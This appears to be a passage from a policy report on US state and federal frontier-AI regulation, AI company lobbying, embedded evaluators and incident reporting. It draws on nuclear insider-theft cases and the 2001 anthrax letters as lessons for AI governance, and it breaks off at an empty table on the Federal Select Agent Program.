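SB 53 and SB 1047 differ mainly in what they require. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require annual audits or ban unreasonably risky releases. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes SB 1047 as the more comprehensive of the two. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it.

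New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The agreed version, which resembles California's law, drops the ban and lowers the maximum fine to $3 million.

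In both states, the governor replaced a duty to avoid dangerous releases with a duty to disclose. Wei's interviewees feared this kind of weakening, and most of the large companies wanted it. Lobbying may have caused it, but a governor may also worry about driving an industry away without being lobbied, and disclosure is a defensible first step when nobody has agreed on how safe a model must be.

The laws have since become stricter again. Illinois's SB 315 brought back independent audits in 2026, and that September OpenAI and Anthropic both backed two more California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405. As first written, SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. Audits probably would not have returned after 2024 if companies controlled state legislatures. But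 private certifiers would need AI developers as customers, so licensing them could give companies a new regulator to influence. Some of Wei's interviewees already doubted the independence of auditors and standards bodies.

Industry has had mixed results elsewhere. In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked the governor to veto a broad AI bill, SB 5, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In Colorado, Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. The state replaced the Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the new law relies on notices to the public, and that the Electronic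 Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, thinks it drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

In Utah, the known opponent of an AI bill was the White House. The bill, proposed by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A state House committee approved it without dissent. The administration then told the state Senate's majority leader that it considered the bill "unfixable", and it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Officials who sincerely believe that state rules hold the country back can produce the outcome companies want without any company asking. Calling this capture would require evidence of where the officials got that belief.

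### The case for one federal law

Companies that cannot stop state laws can ask Congress to override them, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would override state laws for three years, but one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). A group of 203 state lawmakers wrote to oppose a three-year freeze.

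Companies have a reasonable argument for a single law. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, told a panel in December 2026 that conflicting definitions and duties cost small businesses the most and may drive some services out of a state. CCIA also estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. This is a much weaker argument, because most of that sum is extra tax revenue that CCIA's own economist expects from faster AI adoption.

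OpenAI has offered states more than the trade group has in return for overriding their laws. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes a federal law built on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Developers would have to assess severe risks, report incidents, protect unreleased model weights, including against insiders, and hire an independent auditor every year. Once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had enough expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. Congress would then override state laws on the same risks.

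This is stricter than anything California required in 2025. But the centre could only recommend changes, not block a release. If the centre missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could go ahead without penalty. By contrast, a staff shortage at the NRC does not entitle a nuclear plant to a licence. Under OpenAI's plan, Congress could end the evaluations by cutting the centre's budget, without repealing the law, and companies would have a reason to lobby for such cuts. This risk is inferred from the plan's design, and OpenAI asks for generous funding.

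Federal law can set a ceiling, which forbids states to do more, or a floor, which lets stricter state laws stand. A ceiling makes regulatory capture more damaging, because no other government can correct a lenient regulator. Federal nuclear law set a ceiling. Minnesota set tighter limits on a power plant's radioactive releases than the Atomic Energy Commission did, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that the state had no power to do so, and the Supreme Court affirmed.

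Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not yet accepted the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

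In the meantime, the main national arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta signed an accord at the White House promising internal controls, board supervision and external audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A company can quietly drop such a promise. OpenAI's plan for frontier risks, published in 2023, gave important work to its Superalignment team, but Narayanan and colleagues note that the team has since disbanded.

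### What the companies spend

Federal law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million between July and September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

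The $7.5 million total is approximate. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists filings of $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, which add up to $5.79 million. It attributes the difference to accounting, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's. The different definitions make the companies' spending hard to compare, but they don't obviously explain why the total is higher than the sum of the filings.

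Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than AI developers. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, compared with about $6.5 million for Google and $5 million for Microsoft. Anthropic had nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI had nearly doubled it, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, more than any other big technology company.

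Safety laws account for only part of this money. Anthropic's filing also covers children's safety online, chip exports and the cost of electricity for data centres. OpenAI discussed its security tests and asked for protection from antitrust law when competitors share information.

Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections. Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026) reports The Intercept's analysis of Federal Election Commission records. Two networks of political committees spent $50.7 million during the primaries and about $8.5 million before the general election. One, Leading the Future, favours lighter regulation and has the support of OpenAI's president and of investors in the company. The other, Public First, wants stricter rules and has the support of people connected with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,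 gave it $1 million, and his company gave millions more to an affiliated non-profit on condition that it did not use the money for elections.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. His supporters and opponents spent $21.3 million on the race. Campaigns across the country raised more than $16 billion, so the AI networks' share was tiny, but a legislator considering a similar bill will probably care more about what happened to Bores than about the national total.

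The money may also have backfired. In a Data for Progress poll, about three-quarters of likely voters said they would be less likely to back a candidate supported by AI political committees. The Intercept's political reporter linked the drop in spending before the general election to growing public hostility to AI and data centres. Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had helped to stop, beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

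AI companies disagree about regulation, and two networks with ties to AI developers paid to oppose each other. A theory that treats the companies as a single interest cannot explain this. Public First's spending also contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### Why a company might ask for rules

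A company that supports a law may be sincere. One of Wei's interviewees thought some companies really did put public safety first. A sincere company would support rules that could delay its own products, and would take the same position in private as in public. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. Anthropic's late, cautious support for SB 1047 is some evidence of sincerity, because most large developers were still fighting the bill. However, the changes Anthropic had asked for also made the bill easier to comply with.

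A company may instead want rules that hurt its competitors. If that were the main motive, large developers would favour low thresholds and expensive paperwork for everyone. But the laws and bills mostly exempt small developers. Fiefia's bill, for example, would have put its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly because of capture, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. A subtler version of the motive is more plausible. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its rivals have to pay for the same precautions. That would hurt other large developers more than start-ups. A company that supported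 only the duties it already meets would be evidence of this motive.

The remaining possibility is that companies accept a mild law to prevent a stricter one. This would explain why support for disclosure grew after legislators had tried to ban risky releases, and why requests for a federal law so often include preemption of state laws. OpenAI's record fits this explanation fairly well, since the company opposed SB 1047 and now wants Congress to override the states, though the parts of its plan that go further than state law fit less well.

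A company's response to the new version of the FRONTIER Act is a good test of its motives. A company that mainly wants safety, or mainly wants its rivals to bear the same costs, has little reason to oppose a federal floor. One that wants to prevent stricter rules would lose most of what it hoped to gain, because states could still pass them. The test is imperfect because a company could also oppose a floor for Schruers's reason, that fifty different laws are hard to follow. Such a company could show that this was its real concern by accepting a federal ceiling as strict as the toughest state law.

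Documents would be better evidence of capture than public positions. In the dispute over nuclear plants' defences, GAO was able to compare the industry's written objections with each draft. Legislatures publish amendments to AI bills, but usually not companies' private comments. If legislators had to publish those comments, researchers could see which changes followed a request and then ask whether each one also had a good public reason. The disclosure rules that Wei's interviewees thought too weak might not restrain lobbyists, but they would make capture easier to prove, which may be the best argument for them.

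A company can persuade legislators to pass a bad law out of sincere concern, or support a good law out of self-interest, so its motive does not show whether capture has occurred. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that hasty AI laws may give power to the dominant companies, whose expertise lawmakers need. But if those companies want weak regulation or none, as most of Wei's interviewees feared, waiting also gives them what they want, so avoiding regulation does not prevent capture.

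### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and check what it does. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the resident inspector. Since the late 1970s the NRC has stationed its own employees at nuclear power plants, where they watch daily operations and can go almost anywhere without an escort.

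The table compares these inspectors with embedded evaluators and with the annual auditors in OpenAI's federal plan. The comparison is inferred from how each arrangement works.

| Question | NRC resident inspector | Embedded evaluator under a voluntary pledge | Annual auditor in OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The NRC | The company, by agreement with the evaluator | The company |
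| Who pays? | The NRC, which recovers most of its budget from compulsory fees | Whoever the agreement names | The company |
| Who may publish? | The NRC, which withholds sensitive security details | Depends on the agreement | The plan sets no duty to publish the audit |
| Who may halt work? | The NRC, by legal order; the inspector cannot do so alone | The company | The company |

A nuclear plant's owner cannot choose or dismiss a resident inspector, or withhold the fees that help pay for one. An evaluator embedded at an AI company has a reason to soften criticism of the company when their contract is up for renewal. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah legislators are already worried about the same problem with auditors. Fiefia said they were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay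 their auditors.

Working alongside a company's staff can also weaken an outsider's judgment. The NRC limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant, usually to seven years, because people who work together every day tend to become friends and share assumptions. Even so, resident inspectors were at Davis-Besse while acid was corroding the reactor's lid. An inspector on site can see signs of a problem, but someone still has to recognise what they mean and persuade the NRC to act.

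Embedded evaluators may have more expertise than government inspectors, because AI companies can pay far more than the government and an outside research group may attract specialists whom CAISI cannot. They could also watch a model during training, when there is still time to change it. A test before release may come too late to affect what the company has already done with the model internally.

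The evaluator would need a standard to check the company against. A resident inspector can check a plant's operations against its licence and the NRC's regulations. Schruers argued at the December panel that lawmakers must first decide what an AI audit should measure. SB 53 provides a partial answer by requiring large developers to publish their own safety frameworks. An evaluator can then report whether a company follows its framework, although the company still decides how demanding that framework is.

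Congress or a state could fix much of this without creating a full licensing agency. Either could have a public body choose the evaluators and pay them from a compulsory fee, and could give evaluators a legal right to report to CAISI without the company's permission. CSET has proposed legal protection for outside researchers, who now risk losing their accounts or facing legal action when they test a company's models. Evaluators working inside the company would need similar protection to report something it wanted to keep secret.

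Giving evaluators the power to halt work is harder. Even a resident inspector relies on the NRC to order a shutdown, and the United States has no body with that authority over AI. For now, an evaluator who finds during training that a model is dangerous can tell the company's managers, and perhaps the government or the public, but the managers will decide whether to stop the training.

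## Theft and sabotage by employees at nuclear sites

According to Bunn and Sagan, insiders were involved in every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known, though a US government fact sheet, *Insider Threat to Nuclear and Radiological Materials* (2012), says only "almost all". An NRC study counted 32 cases of possibly deliberate damage at 24 American reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of those to insiders too.

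### Podolsk, Koeberg and Doel

Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer, stole 1.5 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium from the Luch plant in Podolsk in 1992. His pay had shrunk when the Soviet Union collapsed, and he got the idea from a newspaper story about a nuclear theft. Camp and Williams, who compare nuclear insiders with spies in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, write that he wanted to buy a new stove and refrigerator. He took the uranium in small amounts while his colleagues were out of the room.

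Three protections failed at Luch. Smirnov could work alone with the uranium, the plant's accounts did not reveal the loss, and no radiation detector caught him on the way out. The plant had still not noticed the loss when police arrested him by chance in an encounter over stolen batteries. His 1.5 kilograms is only about 6 per cent of the IAEA's planning figure for a single device, but the plant might well have missed further thefts of the same size.

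Rodney Wilkinson attacked South Africa's Koeberg nuclear power station in 1982, before it had begun operating. He had worked there as a contractor, stolen the blueprints and taken them to the African National Congress (ANC), which was fighting apartheid. The ANC trained him and encouraged him to carry out the attack himself. Koeberg then rehired him for a temporary job, and he set off explosives on the steel lid of a reactor vessel.

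Camp and Williams found that nobody had checked Wilkinson's background, that colleagues had not reported his drunkenness at work, and that the plant had failed to act on a threat assessment. A check before his first job at the plant might have found little, since he approached the ANC only after he had the blueprints. The plant had a better chance to catch him when he came back. He later received amnesty.

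On 5 August 2014, someone at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium opened a valve meant for emergencies, and about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil drained from the steam turbine. The turbine ran dry and seized up, and the reactor shut down automatically. The damage was in the non-nuclear part of the plant. Belgium's regulator concluded that someone had probably opened the valve deliberately (Nuclear Engineering International, 2014). The reactor did not restart until 19 December. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* gave an early estimate of 30 million euros for repairs, but the Belgian broadcaster BRF later reported a total of nearly 140 million euros for repairs and lost operation.

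Investigators never found out who sabotaged Doel 4. The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that they suspected an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area. They also found locks filled with glue and pumps that someone had shut down. But no camera covered the valve used in the sabotage, and the badge system was poor. The investigating magistrate closed the case after seven years without charging anyone. Electrabel, the plant's operator, says in its statement *Doel 4* that it has since added many cameras, locked more equipment and closed some areas to staff.

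Investigators considered terrorism, but nobody has established a link. The suspicion was plausible because a man with access to a vital area at Doel 4 had already joined a terrorist group. Ilyass Boughalab passed a security review in 2009 and left to fight in Syria in late 2012, according to Bunn and Sagan (2018) in *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*. He left well over a year before someone opened the valve.

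### Ten mistakes

Bunn and Sagan's original guide warns managers against ten mistakes, with examples from banks, armies and bodyguards as well as nuclear sites. The guide lists the mistakes without grouping them, but most have one of four causes.

| Cause | What managers wrongly assume |
|---|---|
| Too much trust | Serious insider problems happen only in other organisations; background checks solve the problem; insiders will not conspire; only people who mean harm are dangerous |
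| Ignored warning signs | Somebody will act on obvious signs of trouble; workplace culture and unhappy staff do not matter |
| Faith in a single safeguard | One good measure is enough; insiders do not know how to get around it; good prevention makes it unnecessary to plan for failure |
| Divided responsibility | Staff follow the security rules |

Casinos and diamond mines expect some employees to steal, but nuclear laboratories and intelligence agencies think of their staff as a carefully chosen elite, and their managers praise loyalty so often that they may come to rely on it. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi of India received death threats in 1984 after ordering an attack on Sikh separatists, and her security officials added guards to stop an attack from outside. Some officials also proposed moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused. Two of those bodyguards, one of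 them her longtime favourite, killed her that October.

Loyal employees can also do harm without meaning to, or for reasons they consider good, and screening for terrorist sympathies would miss them. Oleg Savchuk, a worker at the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania, allegedly put a virus into the control system to show that security needed improving. Bunn and Sagan place the 2001 anthrax letters in the same category, because the scientist suspected of sending them apparently wanted to draw attention to the threat.

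Warning signs are often plain, but colleagues don't report them. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required them to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none did. Yemen arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He is not known to have harmed any of the plants.

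Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems. It found that 97 per cent had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand, and 92 per cent acted after a setback at work such as a demotion or dismissal. Prevention is harder than these figures suggest, because the study covered only saboteurs and does not show how many harmless employees had also worried their colleagues or taken a demotion badly.

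Portal monitors, the radiation detectors at a site's exits, can catch thieves, but relying on them alone is dangerous. At Los Alamos, a monitor caught a technician, Alex Maestas, leaving with 50 grams of gold contaminated with plutonium. But at a Russian institute that Bunn visited in the mid-2000s, staff turned off the more sensitive of two monitors every Thursday because radiation from the building next door set it off. Every employee could know about this gap, and a site's own staff are often best placed to learn when its equipment does not work.

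Faith in prevention can also leave a site unprepared if prevention fails. Bunn and Sagan illustrate this with a nuclear accident. In 2010 a Japanese prefecture planned a drill for an earthquake combined with a nuclear emergency, but the national nuclear safety agency advised that this would alarm residents, so the prefecture practised for heavy snow instead. The following year an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose emergency plan had described a severe accident as "practically unthinkable".

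Security easily fails when each person expects someone else to act. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, and hammered on the wall of a building that held enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of weapons. The protesters were outsiders, but the staff were responsible for the security failure. A new alarm system gave ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking them had been broken for months. Armed guards inside the building heard the hammering before dawn and assumed it was construction work.

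The same thing happened before an American army psychiatrist, Major Nidal Hasan, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. He had openly defended suicide bombing for years, and he had exchanged emails with a well-known terrorist. Two offices of the FBI-led counterterrorism task force each thought the other was following his messages. His superiors had given him good reviews and moved him to another base, a practice known in the army as "packaged for export".

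People also break security rules that get in the way of their work or their pay. Wackenhut, which later supplied mock attackers for nuclear power plants, used to guard Y-12. Its bonuses there depended partly on how well its guards did in exercises. Its managers told the guards in advance how many mock attackers would come and which buildings they would target. The company received top scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. Government inspectors uncovered the cheating in 2004.

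### Vetting and false alarms

In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a Stanford University panel discussion, Sagan called a background check a snapshot. A human reliability programme, by contrast, continues after hiring. It usually combines medical and psychological assessments, drug tests, supervisor reviews and a duty on colleagues to report worrying changes. An employee who causes concern can lose access during an investigation but keep the job.

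The programme relies heavily on employees to report concerns about their colleagues, but they have good reasons to say nothing. Bunn told the panel about a Y-12 worker who reported that a colleague handling highly enriched uranium was behaving strangely. Managers took the colleague off the work for a couple of weeks while they investigated. The worker's boss then complained that the report had left the site without a rare skill and put it weeks behind. Bunn doubted that the worker would ever report anyone again.

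Even a screening programme that everyone supports will mostly flag innocent people, because malicious employees are so rare. Suppose a site has 10,000 employees, five of them malicious, and its screening catches 80 per cent of the malicious employees and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It would flag four malicious employees and about 200 innocent ones. These numbers are invented, but a test this accurate would be very good.

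| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Honest | about 200 | about 9,795 | 9,995 |
| Total | about 204 | about 9,796 | 10,000 |

Only 4 of the 204 flagged employees are malicious. A manager who dismissed everyone on the list would wrongly dismiss about 200 people and still employ one of the five malicious employees. A flagged employee is still about 39 times as likely to be malicious as the average employee, which justifies investigating them further but not dismissing them.

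Most of the employees flagged by a moderately better test would still be honest. For half of them to be guilty, the test would have to flag only about four honest people instead of 200. Repeating the test also produces more false alarms. If the site ran it every year and its mistakes fell at random each time, it would wrongly flag about 18 per cent of honest employees at least once in ten years.

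A second test of a different kind works better. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first test, it would cut the list of 204 to about three guilty and four innocent people. In practice, the two tests' mistakes will often be related. For instance, an innocent employee going through a divorce may worry both a supervisor and a psychologist.

Edwards, Scott and Rodger (2018), of Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory, warn in *Insider Threat* against relying too much on vetting. A site can make vetting less critical by reducing the number of people who need access, which also leaves more time to check each of them.

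### The two-person rule and material accounting

Under the two-person rule, nobody may handle certain material or enter certain areas alone. Each person can see what the other does, so a thief has to deceive the other person or persuade them to help. Luch had no effective rule of this kind in 1992, and Doel introduced one only after the sabotage.

In theory, the rule looks very effective. In the example above, one employee in 2,000 is malicious. If the site pairs people at random and each person's honesty is independent of the other's, the chance that both are malicious is 1/2,000 × 1/2,000, or one in 4 million. A site that formed 1,000 such pairs every working day would expect a malicious pair about once in 16 years. Even then, the two would have to discover that they had the same intentions.

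But a malicious employee can recruit an honest one. Suppose that one colleague in a hundred would agree to help. About one pair in 1,000 includes a malicious employee, so the chance that both members of a pair would take part rises to about one in 100,000, 40 times as high as before. It rises further if the malicious employee can choose whom to work with. According to the CISAC panel, the bodyguards who killed Indira Gandhi arranged to be on duty together.

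Managers can also order subordinates to take part. The director of a Russian radioisotope factory made his staff falsify customs forms. At Elektrokhimpribor, another Russian site, the head of stable isotope production recruited eight colleagues, including engineers, chemists and finance staff, to steal isotopes for sale. Other workers knew and said nothing, because they saw no other way for people there to earn money.

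Criminals can defeat the two-person rule by threatening both people at once. The Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault. In 2004 thieves took the families of two managers hostage and stole £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of being involved in the robbery, but a court acquitted him.

Experts may underestimate how often insiders work together. In a survey of nuclear security specialists that Bunn and Sagan cite, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Yet groups committed about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database. They were more common in a Sandia study of major heists, which involved several insiders more often than just one, partly because large heists are more likely to need several people. In 1998 a group at one of Russia's largest weapons sites tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium,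 possibly enough for a bomb. Russia's security service said it had foiled the attempt.

Bunn and Sagan therefore want security systems to withstand a small group of insiders wherever that is practical. They recommend teams that think like thieves and look for weaknesses. The arithmetic also suggests changing partners often and unpredictably, and not letting staff or their managers choose them, though this is an inference. A drawback is that people who rarely work together may be slower to notice a colleague behaving oddly.

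Material accounting can expose a theft even when both people in the room are dishonest, provided that neither of them keeps the accounts. But measurements are never perfect, so a plant that handles loose material always has small differences between its records and its stock. Managers who are used to these differences may explain away a real loss. Accounting also detects a theft only after it has happened, and Bunn and Sagan write that material is very hard to find once it has left the site.

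### Morale, discrimination and scarce staff

Strict security can make staff less loyal. In the example, about 200 honest people come under suspicion, and their colleagues hear about it. Since many saboteurs act on a grievance, an employer that investigates clumsily may help create insider threats. A CIA officer told Bunn that almost everyone he had recruited as a spy had first felt betrayed by their own organisation. Electrabel also mentions psychological and social consequences for its employees after the sabotage at Doel.

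Bunn and Sagan reply that employers must balance vigilance with trust, and that staff must see investigations as fair. Employers can also reduce grievances fairly easily by listening to complaints, acting on some of them and dealing with bullying managers. It is unclear how much this would help prevent something as serious as nuclear theft, because so few cases are known.

Discrimination is a harder problem. Indira Gandhi might have lived if she had let officials move her Sikh guards, but the low base rate of malicious employees is a reason not to judge people by their religion. Suppose that all five malicious employees at the imaginary site belonged to a minority of 1,000 employees. Excluding the whole minority would punish 995 honest employees to stop five, and it would not stop the next threat if that came from somebody else.

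Suspicion can also ruin an individual. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, with stealing weapons designs for China, but never proved it in court. The judge apologised to him for his treatment. By contrast, some of Hasan's fellow officers feared that disciplining a Muslim would look like discrimination, even though they had years of evidence about his conduct. Both errors are less likely if an employer acts on what people do and applies the same standard to everyone.

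Strict employers may also lose staff to less demanding ones. The cases offer little direct evidence of this, but they show that employers with too few specialists are reluctant to enforce their own rules. The army had only 83 per cent of the medical officers it needed when Hasan's superiors were promoting him, and the Y-12 manager cared more about the lost weeks of work than about the warning. A legal minimum for the whole industry would stop employers in one country from competing by vetting less, though people could still move abroad or to another field. AI researchers can change employers more easily than uranium specialists, so AI companies may need a common standard even more. This is an inference from Bunn and Sagan's evidence, as they do not discuss AI companies.

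### Reporting security failures

Managers could avoid some of these mistakes if they knew about earlier ones, but nuclear operators share lessons from safety incidents far more readily than from security failures. After a safety incident, a plant's staff look for the root cause, and in the United States an industry institute inspects plants to check whether they have applied the lessons. Bunn and Sagan proposed in 2014 that governments analyse security incidents in similar depth and share as much as secrecy allows.

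The public record of insider cases at nuclear sites is thin. The fullest collection that Camp and Williams could find, *Insider Threat Case Studies at Radiological and Nuclear Facilities*, covers seven cases. Los Alamos National Laboratory compiled it with King's College London. King's College London's *Insider Threats* (2015) provides case studies for people who teach nuclear security. Even inside organisations, people forget past cases. Sagan told the CISAC panel that few people at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, knew about its past insider cases.

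Employers keep quiet about theft and sabotage by employees partly to avoid helping thieves and partly to avoid embarrassment. Whatever the motive, countries that never hear about a theft elsewhere lose an incentive to improve their own security. In a survey of experts from 18 countries with weapons-usable material, respondents named incidents far more often than anything else as a major reason for recent security improvements.

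In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Alejandro Ortega (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, uses nuclear reporting as one model for AI, along with aviation and biological research. He proposes requiring developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, setting out the evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. Any later event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident. For example, a developer that had claimed its model could not help a novice attack the electricity grid would have to report a novice who was using it to do so.

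The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and the company's documents to find the root cause, and order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. Such an order goes further than sharing lessons because companies could not ignore it.

Ortega takes two features from the NRC's rules. American plants must report serious events within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and must also report many failures that harmed nobody, because near misses are especially valuable when disasters are too rare to learn from. In 2024, a Connecticut plant notified the NRC that a backup barrier against radiation leaks had been out of service for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was in danger.

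Ortega's definition of an incident gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible, since a vague document is harder to contradict. He acknowledges this and suggests that the agency could review each document before release and insist on certain broad claims. He doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim, and companies and the agency would probably disagree about that.

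The proposal would not yet fill the gap that Bunn and Sagan identified. Its nuclear examples are equipment failures rather than thefts, and it applies only to AI systems that companies have released publicly. An employee who copied the weights of an unreleased model would not trigger a report, though Ortega notes that companies could in principle write the same kind of document for models they use internally. To cover insiders, the rules would also have to require reports of theft, sabotage and serious failures of access control. Companies would be more willing to report these incidents if the agency removed identifying details before sharing the lessons with competitors.

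## The 2001 anthrax letters and the vetting of laboratory staff

In the weeks after September 11, 2001, someone posted letters containing spores of the bacterium that causes anthrax to news organisations and two US senators. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died, according to *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, whose job was to protect people against anthrax.

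### The case against Ivins

Ivins died by suicide the week before the Justice Department announced, in August 2008, that it had intended to seek his indictment. The department closed the investigation in 2010, maintaining that he had acted alone. Because he never stood trial, no court tested the evidence against him, much of which was circumstantial. Investigators pointed to his unexplained late nights in the laboratory shortly before the mailings, and to genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and those in a flask he looked after.

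A National Academies committee that reviewed the science reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source, but that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Even a certain match would not have identified the culprit, because people other than Ivins had access to the flask. The finding doesn't clear Ivins, because the FBI also relied on other evidence. But the FBI had already been wrong once in this case, after investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, for years. The Justice Department cleared him in 2008 after agreeing to a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

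Bunn and Sagan treat Ivins as guilty and list the warning signs that his employer missed. Nobody reviewed the records of therapists who had found him highly dangerous, and nobody reported his complaints about his own dangerous paranoia. Subordinates did report that he behaved bizarrely and that they were afraid of him, but nobody acted. He had been eccentric for so long that the institute had stopped noticing. In 2011, a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists, which a federal court had allowed to read his sealed medical records, concluded that his psychiatric history should have kept him from getting a security clearance.

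The warning signs about Ivins are easier to see in hindsight. Still, the institute should have followed them up, whether or not he sent the letters, because he worked with anthrax.

### How the Federal Select Agent Program works

Before 2001, federal rules on dangerous pathogens dealt mainly with shipping. A laboratory had to register if it sent or received them, but not if it only kept them. In 2002 Congress extended the rules to possession and use. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture now jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. The programme covers only certain agents and toxins, and outside it no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security carries enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024).

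An organisation that wants to hold a select agent must register. It tells the programme which agents it wants, who will have access to them, what work they will do and in which rooms. It also names a responsible official, an employee who must make sure it follows the rules. Inspectors then visit the site. If they are satisfied, the organisation receives a certificate for those agents, which it must usually renew at least every three years. Inspectors return for each renewal and at least once in between, often unannounced. The programme can suspend or revoke a registration and refer violations to other agencies for fines or criminal investigation.

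Everyone who needs access must also pass a security risk assessment, for which the FBI searches electronic records. The law bars, among others, people under indictment for a serious crime, convicted felons, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people the authorities have committed to a mental institution, and anyone federal agencies reasonably suspect of terrorist links. Approval lasts three years, down from five. NSABB learned in 2009 that the FBI was also automatically notified if an approved person was arrested, and had begun checking names against its databases about every six months.

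Such a search might have missed all three warning signs in Ivins's case, because a therapist's opinion is not a court order and someone can frighten colleagues for years without getting a criminal record.

The latest annual figures come from the Federal Select Agent Program's report for 2024:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
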